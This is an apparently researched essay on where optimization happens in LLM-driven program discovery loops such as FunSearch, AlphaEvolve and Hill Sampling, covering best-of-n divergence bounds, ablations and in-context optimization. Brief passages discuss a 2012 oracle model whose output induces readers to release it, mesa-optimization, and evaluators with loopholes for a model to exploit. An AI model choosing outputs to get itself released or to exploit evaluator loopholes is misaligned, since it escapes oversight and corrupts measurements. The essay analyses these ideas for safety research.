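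A useful baseline for a discovery loop is what the same generator produces from the starting prompt without selection among its samples. The generator's training affects both the baseline and the loop's output, so pressure measured against this baseline comes from the loop.

### The best of a thousand samples

The simplest kind of selection draws n samples from the generator, scores them and keeps the best. There is no feedback, so every sample comes from the same prompt. How far this shifts the output is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let p(y) be the probability that the generator produces program y, and q(y) the probability that y is the program kept. The divergence is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over programs drawn from q. It is zero if selection changes nothing. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.

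For the best of n samples, the shift is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n nats.

This formula comes from replacing each program's score with its rank u, the share of the generator's output that scores lower. An ordinary sample's rank is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. The rank of the best of n samples has density n × uⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n can be the best and the other n − 1 must all rank below it. The divergence is the average of log(n × uⁿ⁻¹) over the best sample's rank, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That last average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

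With n = 1,000, the formula gives 6.9 − 1.0, or about 5.9 nats (8.5 bits). A million samples, about as many as FunSearch used, give at most 12.8 nats (18.5 bits), so a thousand times as much sampling adds only 10 bits.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound. Many earlier papers had treated it as exact. It is exact only if no two samples ever tie, and two copies of the same program count as a tie. The 2024 paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, the best sample is soon almost always the better output, so the shift can never exceed one bit, while the formula's value keeps growing.

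The formula's error is small for a model that can write a huge variety of programs, as long as different programs get different scores. Beirami and colleagues show that if no single output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With 1,000 samples and no program more likely than one in 200 million, this limit is about 0.01 nats. But cap set sizes are whole numbers, so many different programs tie, and the true shift is smaller than the formula gives.

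The 8.5 bits measure how selective the process was, not how good the winner is. The formula gives the same bound for the best of 1,000 random character strings, which is still gibberish, as for the best of 1,000 programs from a good model, which might set a record. A faulty evaluator can also produce as large a shift as a sound one.

A low number of bits doesn't rule out large side effects either. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is to stop a certain coin from landing heads on its next flip. Chance alone would achieve this half the time, so the AI can exert at most about one bit of optimization. That limit stays the same even if the AI vaporizes the coin and then builds a shell of machinery around a star to power an endless check that the coin is gone.

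### Keeping each improvement

Selection needs far fewer samples with feedback, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a record-breaking program needs three improvements to the starting program, each building on the one before. Whichever program is in the prompt, the next sample has a 1 in 100 chance of adding the next improvement and, if it does, the same chance of also adding the one after that.

If every prompt contains the starting program, all three improvements have to appear in the same sample. The chance of that is (1/100)³, or one in a million, so the search takes a million samples on average. If the loop instead keeps each improvement as soon as it appears and puts the improved program in the next prompt, it needs about 100 samples for each one, or about 300 in total. In general, k improvements that each have a chance p take about 1/pᵏ samples if they must appear together and about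 k/p if they can be found one at a time. For ten improvements with a 1/100 chance each, that is about 10²⁰ samples together or about 1,000 one at a time.

The two searches end with equally improbable programs. Beirami and colleagues also analyse a method that keeps sampling until a program reaches a set score. If a share w of the generator's output reaches that score, the method takes 1/w samples on average and shifts the output by log(1/w) nats. Each improvement in the example is a step of this kind with w = 1/100, which is a shift of 4.6 nats. The three improvements add up to 13.8 nats, the same as a single jump with odds of one in a million.

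Yudkowsky's measure therefore gives both searches about 20 bits, even though one took over 3,000 times as many samples as the other. Readers of his post complained early on that the measure did not count trials. One reply, in the comments on *How to measure optimisation power*, was that the measure already accounts for resource use, since a system that runs out of time or memory before finding anything scores zero. But that penalizes only searches that fail, and both of these succeed.

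The saving disappears if the intermediate steps do not raise the score. Suppose the evaluator gives 1 to a program with all three improvements and 0 to every other program. A program with one or two improvements then scores the same as the starting program, so a loop that replaces its parent program only with a higher-scoring one never builds on it. The search again takes a million samples.

Accepting ties only partly solves the problem. Suppose now that each sample makes a single change, which adds the next improvement one time in 100 and undoes the latest one half the time. If the score counts improvements, a loop that keeps its best program still needs 300 samples on average. With the all-or-nothing score, a loop that moves to every tied program keeps losing improvements and needs about 260,000 samples on average.

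Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) built a real loop that is almost this simple in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*. It stores only the best program so far. In each round, a frozen model writes 64 or 512 edits of that program, and the best edit replaces it if it scores at least as well. They accept ties in the hope of more variety. Their baseline uses the same frozen model but always edits the original program, like the search that needed a million samples. Keeping the best program clearly helped on a problem about packing circles into a square. It had no significant effect on a problem about sums and differences of sets, so the saving in the example is not guaranteed in practice.

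### Selection and control

A baseline is easier to find for some processes than for others. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) uses roughly this difference to divide optimization into selection and control. A selection process can try and evaluate one option after another, and only its final choice matters. His example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly alters a candidate solution and scores the result. An easy baseline for its final choice is an option picked at random from the same set.

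A control process gets only one attempt. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which adjusts its course as its sensors detect where the heat is. Each turn affects where the missile can go next, and it cannot fly the route again to see whether another turn would have been better. To measure its optimization power, an analyst has to imagine other flights the missile could have taken and decide which count as unguided.

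A discovery loop is a selection process. FunSearch can discard nearly all of its million programs and lose only computing time. But a loop's products may be used for control. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for placing jobs on machines in Google's data centres. During the search, bad placements happened only in a simulator. Now that the rule is in use, a bad placement wastes real capacity before anything can correct it.

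Control processes can also contain selection. A chess program cannot take back a move in a real game, but it chooses the move by searching through possible positions. Similarly, the 2012 oracle compares many answers before its operators read a single one.

Demski also finds control inside selection. A good search algorithm has to choose well which option to evaluate next, because every evaluation takes computing time. In FunSearch, the generator and the rule for choosing parents both influence that choice. Demski is still somewhat confused about the distinction between selection and control, and he suspects it is more about ways of analysing a system than about kinds of system. For example, a game-playing AI can be analysed as either one.

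### Reversing the score

We can find out which part of a system exerts optimization pressure by holding the model fixed and reversing the score, so that the worst programs count as the best. A part that was steering towards high scores will start steering the other way, while a part that only supplies material will behave as before.

This test closely resembles the definition of an agent in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). Under that definition, an agent is a system that would adapt its way of choosing actions if those actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

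Their main example is a mouse on an icy track of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. It goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7, while choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, the mouse switches to left. If the ice sent the mouse left or right at random regardless of its choice, the position of the cheese would stop affecting that choice, which shows that the mouse was choosing a direction to get the cheese.

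With a fixed prompt, reversing the score does not change the output probabilities of FunSearch's generator taken by itself. The weights and the prompt stay the same, and the prompt contains neither the numerical scores nor the code that computes them. Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about systems trained by reinforcement learning. Such a system is frozen after training and generally will not adapt if its actions start to have different effects, so they do not count it as an agent, but they do count the system together with its training process. They treat a thermostat the same way. It will not adapt if someone converts the heater it controls into a cooler, although its designers would have built it differently if they had known.

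This result for the generator holds only when the prompt is fixed. AlphaEvolve's prompts include scores and a description of the evaluator, so a reversal could appear in the prompts, and a frozen model might respond to it.

The result also covers only this score. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe the possibility that a trained model is itself an optimizer, which they call mesa-optimization. They count a system as an optimizer if it internally searches for options that do well on an objective represented inside it. A generator could in principle do this for an objective unrelated to cap sets. Reversing the cap set score would not affect such a search, so the test cannot detect it.

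The whole loop responds very differently. Nobody seems to have run FunSearch with the sign of the score reversed, but its rules make the result predictable. The selection rule would favour programs that build smaller sets as strongly as it now favours those that build larger ones. The prompt would present the program with the smaller set as the improved version, and the unchanged generator would continue the pattern in that direction. Over many cycles, the database would fill with programs that build small sets.

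One way to check that the pressure passes through selection is to make FunSearch ignore the scores when it chooses parents, orders them in the prompt and resets the islands. Reversing the score would then not change which programs the generator writes.

Even after a reversal, FunSearch's greedy skeleton would still push towards large sets, because it adds every list it can. The reversed search would have to look for priority functions that rule out the remaining lists as early as possible. Both the selection of programs and the skeleton therefore create pressure towards large sets in the cap set runs.

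By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the whole loop is an agent whose objective is the score, because it adapts when programs start to earn different scores. This is a weaker kind of agency than the kind discussed in the debate about oracles. The loop adapts only to evaluator scores already in its database, and its rules don't predict what a program will do in the world.

If someone reverses the 2012 oracle's utility function, its next answer will be the one that used to rank last. An oracle whose only goal was accuracy would then give the least accurate answer it could find. This change requires no outside loop because the oracle itself selects the answer.

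The oracle also changes its answers when their effects change. If the special output e in the escape model led readers to switch the oracle off instead of releasing it, and the oracle could predict this, it would output something else. The counterfactual oracle is an intermediate case. Reversing its score makes its answers inaccurate, but changing how readers react does not affect its answers, because it is scored only on answers that nobody reads.

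### The objection that pretraining has already done the work

A sceptic could object that the chosen baseline leaves out most of the optimization. The generator learned to write working code during training, which was itself an enormous amount of optimization. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 2⁵⁰⁰ strings of a certain length is a function that runs, and that half of the model's samples run. The model has then already supplied 499 bits of optimization compared with random strings, while picking the best of a million samples adds at most 18.5 bits.

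The arithmetic is correct, but the two numbers measure progress towards different things. The 499 bits measure the progress from random characters to code that runs, which is equally useful for finding large cap sets and small ones. Reversing the score changes which running programs the loop keeps, but not the 499 bits.

Yudkowsky discusses a similar case, the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers put optimization effort into building it once, but the machine still had to find good moves in every game. Developers likewise pretrain a language model once, before anyone has chosen a problem, and each new problem still needs its own search.

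The objection is stronger if the model has learned something about the problem. A model that had learned a good construction for large cap sets might tend to write it whether the score rewarded large sets or small ones. This tendency would help the search for large sets and hinder the search for small ones. Researchers could look for this bias by running the loop in both directions and comparing each result with a run that ignores the scores. A difference between the two directions would not prove the bias, since small sets might be easier or harder to find than large ones, but researchers could compare the results with those from a model that had learned nothing about cap sets.

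Training also sets the odds at each step, so the loop's share of the credit depends on the model. If a better model raises the chance of each improvement in the three-step example from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, the loop needs about 30 samples instead of 300, and finding all three improvements at once takes 1,000 samples instead of a million. Feedback then reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of about 33, down from more than 3,000. The loop may therefore matter less on a given problem as models improve, but experiments are needed to measure how much it matters for current systems.

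### The objection that "where" has no single answer

Another objection is that optimization doesn't happen in any one place. Evan Hubinger said on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is notoriously difficult to define and has many competing definitions. Kenton and colleagues accept that their own results depend on which variables an analyst puts in the model. Their example is a common reinforcement learning design in which a critic predicts the reward of each action and an actor uses those predictions to choose actions. A detailed model of this system contains two agents with different objectives, while a coarser model contains only one. Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate.

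AlphaEvolve's work on matrix multiplication shows that optimization can happen at several layers. If the numerical optimizer's error measure were reversed, it would start making the multiplication method worse within a single run. If the loop's score for whole optimizers were reversed, AlphaEvolve would have a database of bad optimizers after many cycles. If the people running the loop wanted something else, they would write a different evaluator before the next run.

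Each of these processes optimizes something, so the question of where optimization happens has a definite answer only when it specifies a score, a period of time and the parts that stay fixed. In a FunSearch run, reversing the score does not affect the generator when it draws a single sample from a fixed prompt, but it does affect the loop over thousands of samples, when the prompts can change.

The word "agent" is harder to settle this way. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) offers a definition that, unlike the one by Kenton and colleagues, does not depend on how a system came into being. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the decision-maker cannot see the full state of the world. An analyst looks for a consistent way to interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about such a problem. Even a machine with no outputs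 can be interpreted this way, with "actions" that exist only in the interpretation. Being frozen would not disqualify a generator. But even if FunSearch's generator counts as an agent under this definition, it should still assign the same probabilities to the next program when the score is reversed and the prompt stays the same.

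## What experiments show about the source of the improvement

Reversing the score is mostly a thought experiment so far. To find out what makes real loops improve, researchers run ablations, in which they remove or replace one part and see how much worse the results get.

A record-breaking program's score can come from four sources, each of which needs a different test. The language model may have learned a good approach in training. Selection may pick one rare good program out of thousands of ordinary ones. Feedback, which here means putting earlier programs back into the prompt, may let the model improve on them. And people may have done much of the work before the run by choosing the evaluator, the starting program, the hints in the prompt and the range of answers the search could reach.

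| Source | A test that isolates it |
|---|---|
| The model's prior knowledge | Use a stronger or weaker model in the same loop |
| Selection | Fill the prompts with randomly chosen earlier programs instead of high-scoring ones |
| Feedback | Give the model the original prompt every time and still keep the best program at the end |
| The human set-up | Change the formulation, the evaluator or the hints, then run the same search again |

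Selection is the hardest part to remove because researchers still keep the best program at the end of each of these tests. They can only vary whether they also use the scores to choose what the model sees during the search.

### What the developers tested

Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that FunSearch tended to do much better when a person supplied a skeleton and left only the critical function to evolve, a gain that came from the human set-up. They also found that including two earlier programs in the prompt worked better than including one, which is an effect of feedback. To test how much the model contributed, they compared Codey with StarCoder, an open model for code. The choice made little difference as long as the model had trained on enough code, so they used a fast model rather than a slower, better one.

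Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve with one part switched off at a time. A version that always edited the initial program, which removes feedback but keeps selection, did significantly worse. Results were also worse when the system used only small language models, had no background material in the prompt, or could change only a single function instead of whole files. Progress was slower without evolved instructions for the model.

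The two systems therefore differ in how much a better model helps, likely because of their prompts. FunSearch's prompt contains almost nothing about the problem, so its model can make little use of whatever it learned about cap sets in training, while AlphaEvolve's prompt describes the problem in detail.

These ablations all removed parts from a system that Novikov and colleagues had designed to work with every part in place. The drop in performance shows that AlphaEvolve relies on feedback, but a simpler system designed without feedback from the start might do just as well.

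### Sampling without feedback

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) built two such systems and compared them with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source loop with islands, several models and elaborate rules for choosing parent programs.

The simplest method tested is independent sampling, which sends the same prompt to the model 2,000 times, scores the programs and keeps the best. No program goes back into a prompt, so this method removes feedback. It still applies selection, up to about 9.5 bits by the best-of-n formula.

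Sequential conditioned sampling adds a crude kind of feedback. The model first writes a batch of 20 programs. In later batches, the prompt for each new program also contains three programs from the previous batch, with their scores. These are chosen at random from the programs that ran, regardless of score. The method starts again from scratch after ten batches, and six such trials produce 1,200 programs.

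Gideoni and colleagues tested each method on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, with a budget of $20 in model calls per problem. All the methods used Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, which contained few hints. AlphaEvolve's published results are in the last column only for reference, because it probably had a much larger budget and certainly had more expert advice.

| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential conditioned sampling | AlphaEvolve |
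|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
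| Ratio of largest to smallest distance, 16 points (lower) | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Circle packing (higher) | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential conditioned sampling did so on six. The simple methods were also faster, taking one to three hours per problem compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they can run many samples at once.

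This is a striking result for methods that fit in a single file of code, but the four successes of independent sampling are weaker than the count suggests. Two are ties in which every method reached the same number, and the other two are wins on problems where all three methods did badly. Independent sampling won the kissing number problem with 438 spheres against 402, but mathematicians already had a configuration of 592 before AlphaEvolve. The other win was on sums and differences of sets, where the earlier record was 1.14465. ShinkaEvolve won the remaining five problems. Its clearest win was on the second autocorrelation inequality, where it passed the pre-AlphaEvolve record of 0.8892 and neither simple method did.

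The experiments cost over 70 dollars per problem, so ShinkaEvolve got only one run on each, and luck may have affected its results. Still, the comparison does not seem biased against it. Gideoni and colleagues adjusted its settings because the defaults were not competitive, and Robert Lange, the first author of the ShinkaEvolve paper, helped with the runs.

They found similar results on programming contest problems, where each method wrote only 50 programs and both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten. One explanation they suggest is that ShinkaEvolve often edits files instead of rewriting them, which is inefficient with so few attempts. Another is that a loop that always builds on earlier programs can keep developing a poor approach.

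Another test examined selection by having the methods design scaffolds, which are sequences of language model calls for answering competition mathematics questions. Each scaffold was scored on 30 questions, asked three times each, and the scaffolds with the top scores were mostly lucky. Their accuracy fell by more than 10 per cent on the next year's questions, compared with about 5 per cent for a majority vote among several answers. After more careful scoring, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold and the one from independent sampling were indistinguishable. Selection helps only as far as the evaluator can measure reliably, which is easier for a cap set's size than for a scaffold's accuracy because the size is the same every time it is measured.

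### Changing the problem

Gideoni and colleagues attribute most of the remaining room for improvement to the human set-up, and their main evidence is the uncertainty inequality. This inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Each is never negative beyond some distance from zero. The product of these two distances cannot fall below a certain constant, and any function with a small product gives an upper bound on that constant.

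AlphaEvolve used a formulation from earlier mathematicians that assembles the function from four standard building blocks and leaves three numbers to choose. Within this formulation, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight building blocks and rescaled the polynomials inside them, because the original scaling caused numerical errors at higher orders. Every method they ran then reached 0.3482 with the same $20 budget. Changing the formulation lowered the bound about 20 times as much as searching within the old one had.

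They also made some problems smaller. When no circle could have a radius above 0.1, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods stopped at the same total radius of 2.514, below the usual 2.636.

The uncertainty inequality is a favourable case for their argument because it has the smallest search space of the nine problems. It has only three numbers to choose, so any competent method can search it thoroughly. The choice of method clearly mattered for the second autocorrelation inequality, which allows functions with any number of steps. The bound of 0.3482 for the uncertainty inequality is also an improvement only under AlphaEvolve's formulation, so it is not necessarily a record.

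The set-up also includes hints in the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes hints such as placing circles carefully at corners and edges and using a particular software package. With this prompt it reached its best published result in three runs out of three, and with a minimal prompt in one out of three. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance. If the prompt made no difference and four of the six runs succeeded, all three runs with the standard prompt would be among the successes one time in five. The same hints made both simple methods slightly worse, perhaps because the hints were written to correct ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes.

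*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports a more dramatic case. Bogdan Georgiev and three co-authors, including Terence Tao, asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets in a plane of q² points. In such a set, every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. At first, AlphaEvolve found only sets that leave out on the order of q log q points. The researchers then told it that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, which is far more when q is large, but not how to build one. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that leave out some fixed fraction of q^(3/2) points, and eventually found several that match the best known size.

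Credit for the improvement is hard to divide between the person and the model. One sentence from the person led to it, but that sentence contained no construction. The model may have learned relevant mathematics in training and used it only after the prompt made clear that a better answer existed.

The evaluator can also make a problem easier. For a problem about cylinders that must all touch one another, the natural score is the number that touch. Georgiev and colleagues instead scored the distances between the cylinders, so that cylinders that nearly touched scored better than those far apart, and the search was faster and more successful. They also found that experts in a problem's subject always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than other users. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which describes a related loop, adds that people have to design the evaluator by hand so that it has no loopholes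 for the model to exploit.

Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem in a few hours at most, while the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* spent months on it.

### Building on the best program

Independent sampling and ShinkaEvolve differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of feedback. The Hill Sampling experiments by Beck and colleagues come closer because they make only one change to repeated sampling. Repeated sampling always edits the original program, while Hill Sampling edits the best program found so far, in rounds of N samples.

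They gave each of three problems a different open-weight model, and each method three runs with the same number of samples:

| Problem | Model | Samples per run |
|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles into a square | gpt-oss-20b | 12,800 |
| Sums and differences of sets | OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 38,400 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Instruct | 5,120 |

Only versions of Hill Sampling reached the top score on circle packing. Hill Sampling was also the strongest on the overlap problem, which asks how small the largest overlap between a function and its complement can be as one slides over the other. Repeated sampling did well on that problem on average, but none of its runs matched Hill Sampling's best. The methods did not differ significantly on sums and differences of sets.

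The best Hill Sampling run on circle packing reached 2.635983, just above AlphaEvolve's 2.635863, in under five hours on eight graphics processors. It beat the previous published record by less than a hundred-millionth, so the result is notable mainly because the method is so simple. A longer run on the overlap problem also slightly beat AlphaEvolve's result.

Beck and colleagues varied N, the number of samples per round, to trade rounds of feedback against stricter selection within each round. For the same total number of samples, the overlap problem gets 80 rounds with N = 64 but only ten with N = 512. The larger batches did best, so a few chances to build on a better program were enough, provided that each followed strict selection.

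They then tried to improve on the rule for this problem. They kept several top programs, added random or deliberately dissimilar ones, divided the search into separate populations, and showed the model the output of earlier programs. None of these changes helped significantly, and most made the results worse. AlphaEvolve's ablations suggest that at least some of these features do help, but AlphaEvolve used larger models on longer programs.

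The poor result on sets seems to come mostly from the set-up. Hill Sampling reached 1.1095, about 96 per cent of AlphaEvolve's score, with a program it found in the second round. The starting code looks for sets of whole numbers below 250, while the best known sets are sparse and can run into the millions. Edits that keep to small numbers cannot improve the result much, however many times the loop repeats. In a separate run, Beck and colleagues removed the starting code, switched to gpt-oss-20b, gave programs more time and mentioned in the prompt that the known solution is sparse. That run reached 99 per cent of AlphaEvolve's score. Because they made all these changes together, the run doesn't show how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the hint.

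Beck and colleagues dispute how widely the results of Gideoni and colleagues apply. They object that neither simple method consistently beats both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on any kind of task, and that both simple methods do worse on the three problems they tested themselves. If this means worse than Hill Sampling, the scores support the claim for circle packing and the overlap problem but not for sets, where independent sampling reached 1.1237 and the main Hill Sampling experiment reached 1.1095. Any such comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and budgets.

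The two groups also got different results about hints. On circle packing, Hill Sampling reached the same best score without the expert prompt and starting code, whereas ShinkaEvolve usually missed its best score without its hints. On the overlap problem, removing the starting code made Hill Sampling's results much worse. Both groups agree that many of the components in current loops are unnecessary, but they disagree about whether a simple method should favour its best program. Beck and colleagues have the better evidence on this question for circle packing and the overlap problem, because they changed only whether the method favoured its best program.

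### A higher average and a lower maximum

Beck and colleagues also retrained the model instead of keeping its weights frozen. They used a method called evolution strategies. They made 64 copies of the model, added a little random noise to each copy's weights, and scored what each copy wrote. They then shifted the model's weights towards the noise that produced high scores. The learning rate sets the size of the shift.

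On circle packing, updating the weights raised the mean score of the model's programs but lowered the best score. The best program came with a learning rate of zero, which means the method tried noisy copies of the model without updating its weights. Sampling from the unaltered model worked better than sampling from noisy copies, and Hill Sampling worked better still. On the overlap problem, adding weight updates to Hill Sampling did not improve the results.

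A model with a lower mean score can still reach a higher maximum. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of scoring 100 on each try and otherwise scores 50, while another always scores 60. The second has the higher mean, 60 against 50.5. But in a thousand tries the first is almost certain to score 100 at least once, and a discovery loop needs only one such program. Training that rewards the mean score can turn the first model into the second.

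This may not be the whole explanation. Beck and colleagues also tried rewarding each altered copy for the best of eight programs instead of the average, and raising the temperature when the model's output became less varied. Neither change made the weight updates worthwhile. Reinforcement learning updates weights differently, so these results do not show whether it would help.

### Where feedback and selection clearly matter

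*DeltaEvolve* (2026), by Jiachen Jiang, Tianyu Ding and Zhihui Zhu, provides the strongest evidence that scores should decide what the model sees. It compares three versions of an AlphaEvolve-style loop. The standard version shows the model high-scoring programs with their scores. Another shows the same kind of programs without the scores, and a third shows the scores but picks programs at random from all those written so far. Performance collapsed with random programs. Hiding the scores mattered much less, so the model seems to learn more from good programs than from their scores.

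This seems to conflict with the success of sequential conditioned sampling, which also picks programs at random. The difference is that sequential conditioned sampling draws only from the latest batch and starts afresh after ten batches, so a bad early program cannot keep coming back. It may also matter that Gideoni and colleagues used a strong model that could often write a good program with little help.

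Feedback was essential when Gideoni and colleagues tested the methods on ten Kaggle competitions, in which entrants build machine learning systems to make predictions from a dataset. Programs written in one attempt almost never ran, because the data had quirks that the competition's description did not mention. The researchers had to let both simple methods use error messages to repair each program until it ran. Even then, independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, a loop designed for these competitions, on only two of the ten. Sequential conditioned sampling matched or beat AIDE on six, and it beat independent sampling on seven.

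The design of the loop can matter too. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another open-source system that outperformed both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with matched settings and budgets. But Gideoni and colleagues cite later work by George Tsoukalas and others in which a very simple loop with a budget of hundreds of dollars was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs. According to Beck and colleagues, Akshat Gupta and others compared many loops in 2026 and found none that was best everywhere.

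### When a better model changes the result

Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on an autocorrelation inequality 50 times with a cheap model and 20 times with an expensive one. The cheap model could match the expensive one by making about twice as many calls. It cost roughly a fifteenth as much per input token and a thirtieth as much per output token, so running it many times was the cheapest way to beat the published bound, at a total cost of a few dollars.

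For Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions, so whether the loop could reach them depended on the choice of model. But runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in a cheap one, perhaps because the cheap model's different, mostly weaker suggestions made the candidates more varied.

Hill Sampling gives a smaller example. Replacing the Mistral model with gpt-oss-20b, while keeping the loop's rule the same, lowered the best score on the overlap problem from 0.380898 to 0.380882. That difference is more than half the margin by which the original run had beaten AlphaEvolve.

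### How far the credit can be divided

These experiments can measure how much a loop loses on a given problem when one part changes, but they can't assign each part a fixed share of the improvement. In the three-step example, a better model and feedback together cut the search from a million samples to 30. Adding the better model first makes the search 1,000 times shorter, and adding feedback then makes it another 33 times shorter. Adding feedback first makes the search more than 3,000 times shorter, and the better model then makes it another 10 times shorter. Both ways of dividing the improvement are correct, and nothing in the run favours either.

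The problems differ mostly in whether good answers come in one step or many. When a single sample can contain a program that solves the whole problem, as with the three numbers of the uncertainty inequality, every method reaches the same result, and only a new formulation improves on it. Feedback helps more when a good answer takes several improvements and each one raises the score, as in circle packing. It helps little if the starting program leads the search in the wrong direction, as it did for sets. If the model lacks an idea that the answer requires, as the cheap model apparently did for Nikodym sets, more samples or rounds don't reliably make up for it.

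The frozen model therefore contributes to the improvement, sometimes decisively, but in a different way from the loop. The model determines which programs are likely to appear after a given prompt. Selection and feedback determine which prompts it gets and which of its programs survive, and on several of these problems they were enough to beat published records without any change to the model's weights. People chose what would count as a better program. In the clearest direct comparison, on the uncertainty inequality, how they formulated the problem mattered more than which search method was used.

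## Whether a frozen model can still pursue a goal

A generator with fixed weights can help to beat published records, while the loop around it does the selecting. It is tempting to infer that the generator itself isn't after a high score, or after anything else, and so lacks what made the 2012 oracle dangerous. Written out, the argument is:

1. The scores in the loop never change the generator's weights.
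2. A disposition to pursue the score can arise only through weight changes driven by the score.
3. So the generator does not pursue the score.
4. A generator that does not pursue the score has no other goal that matters.
5. So the generator is not the oracle of 2012.

Here, a system pursues the score if it chooses outputs for their expected effect on the score and would choose different outputs if those raised the score instead. The conclusions follow from the premises, so the argument can fail only if premise 1, 2 or 4 is false.

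Premise 1 holds because it only restates what "frozen" means. Training a later Gemini model on AlphaEvolve's results would not change this, because that training would affect the generator in a future loop, not the one that produced those results.

### Learning from the prompt

Premise 2 leaves out the prompt, which can greatly change a frozen model's behaviour. Suppose a prompt lists ten invented nouns, each with a plural that starts with "ka-", and ends with an eleventh noun. A capable model will usually start that noun's plural with "ka-" too, and will return to ordinary plurals in the next request. Researchers call this in-context learning, in which the model picks up a rule from the prompt without any change to its weights.

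*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives a frozen model a prompt that describes a problem, lists up to 20 of the best earlier solutions with their scores, from worst to best, and asks for a new solution. The model writes eight, an evaluator scores them, and the best 20 so far go into the next prompt. This is a small discovery loop in which the generator receives the scores as input.

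In the simplest test, the model had to find two numbers, the slope and intercept of a line through 50 noisy points. It was given the pairs it had already tried and the error for each, but not the points or the formula for the error. When the error fell from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), GPT-4 tended to try (8, 4) next. On average, it found the best pair after trying about 17 pairs when the answer lay near the starting guesses, and about 116 in the hardest case, when the answer lay well outside them.

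The ability declined on larger problems. GPT-4 found the shortest round trip through ten cities on all five test maps. With 50 cities, it never found the shortest route, and its routes were on average 11 per cent longer than the shortest, slightly worse than those produced by a simple textbook rule. GPT-3.5-turbo's routes were 133 per cent longer than the shortest.

Yang and colleagues mainly used the loop to search for a good instruction to put before the answer to a school mathematics problem. With "Let's solve the problem", the model answering the questions got 60.8 per cent right. The best instruction the loop found raised this to 80.2 per cent, compared with 71.8 per cent for the well-known "Let's think step by step". As a check, they had the model write 50 instructions at once from only the first instruction and its score. None beat that first instruction, whereas the loop had reached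 76.3 per cent by its fifth step, after about 40 instructions.

Hiding the scores while keeping the instructions in order made the results worse, so the model was using the scores as well as the examples. Hiding the scores mattered much less in *DeltaEvolve*, perhaps because a program's quality is easier to judge from its text than a one-line instruction's.

This design still relies partly on selection, because only the best 20 solutions reach the prompt. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) removed selection by keeping every earlier attempt in the prompt, good or bad, as far as space allowed, with a number labelled "Reward" next to it. One task was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four given numbers by arithmetic to make 24. After 50 attempts, GPT-4.1 had solved 90 per cent of 100 puzzles with this method, while picking the best of many independent attempts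 solved 49 per cent. The independent attempts had an advantage, because the researchers used the true answers to pick the best one. The rewards in the prompt were only GPT-4.1's own estimates, from 0 to 3, of how likely each step was to lead to 24.

Performance dropped when Song and colleagues either set every reward to zero or kept only the last three attempts in the prompt. They also examined attention heads in another model, Qwen3-32B. These components determine how much the model draws on each earlier piece of text. In 29 per cent of the heads they examined, attention to an earlier response varied with whether it had received a high or a low reward, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance.

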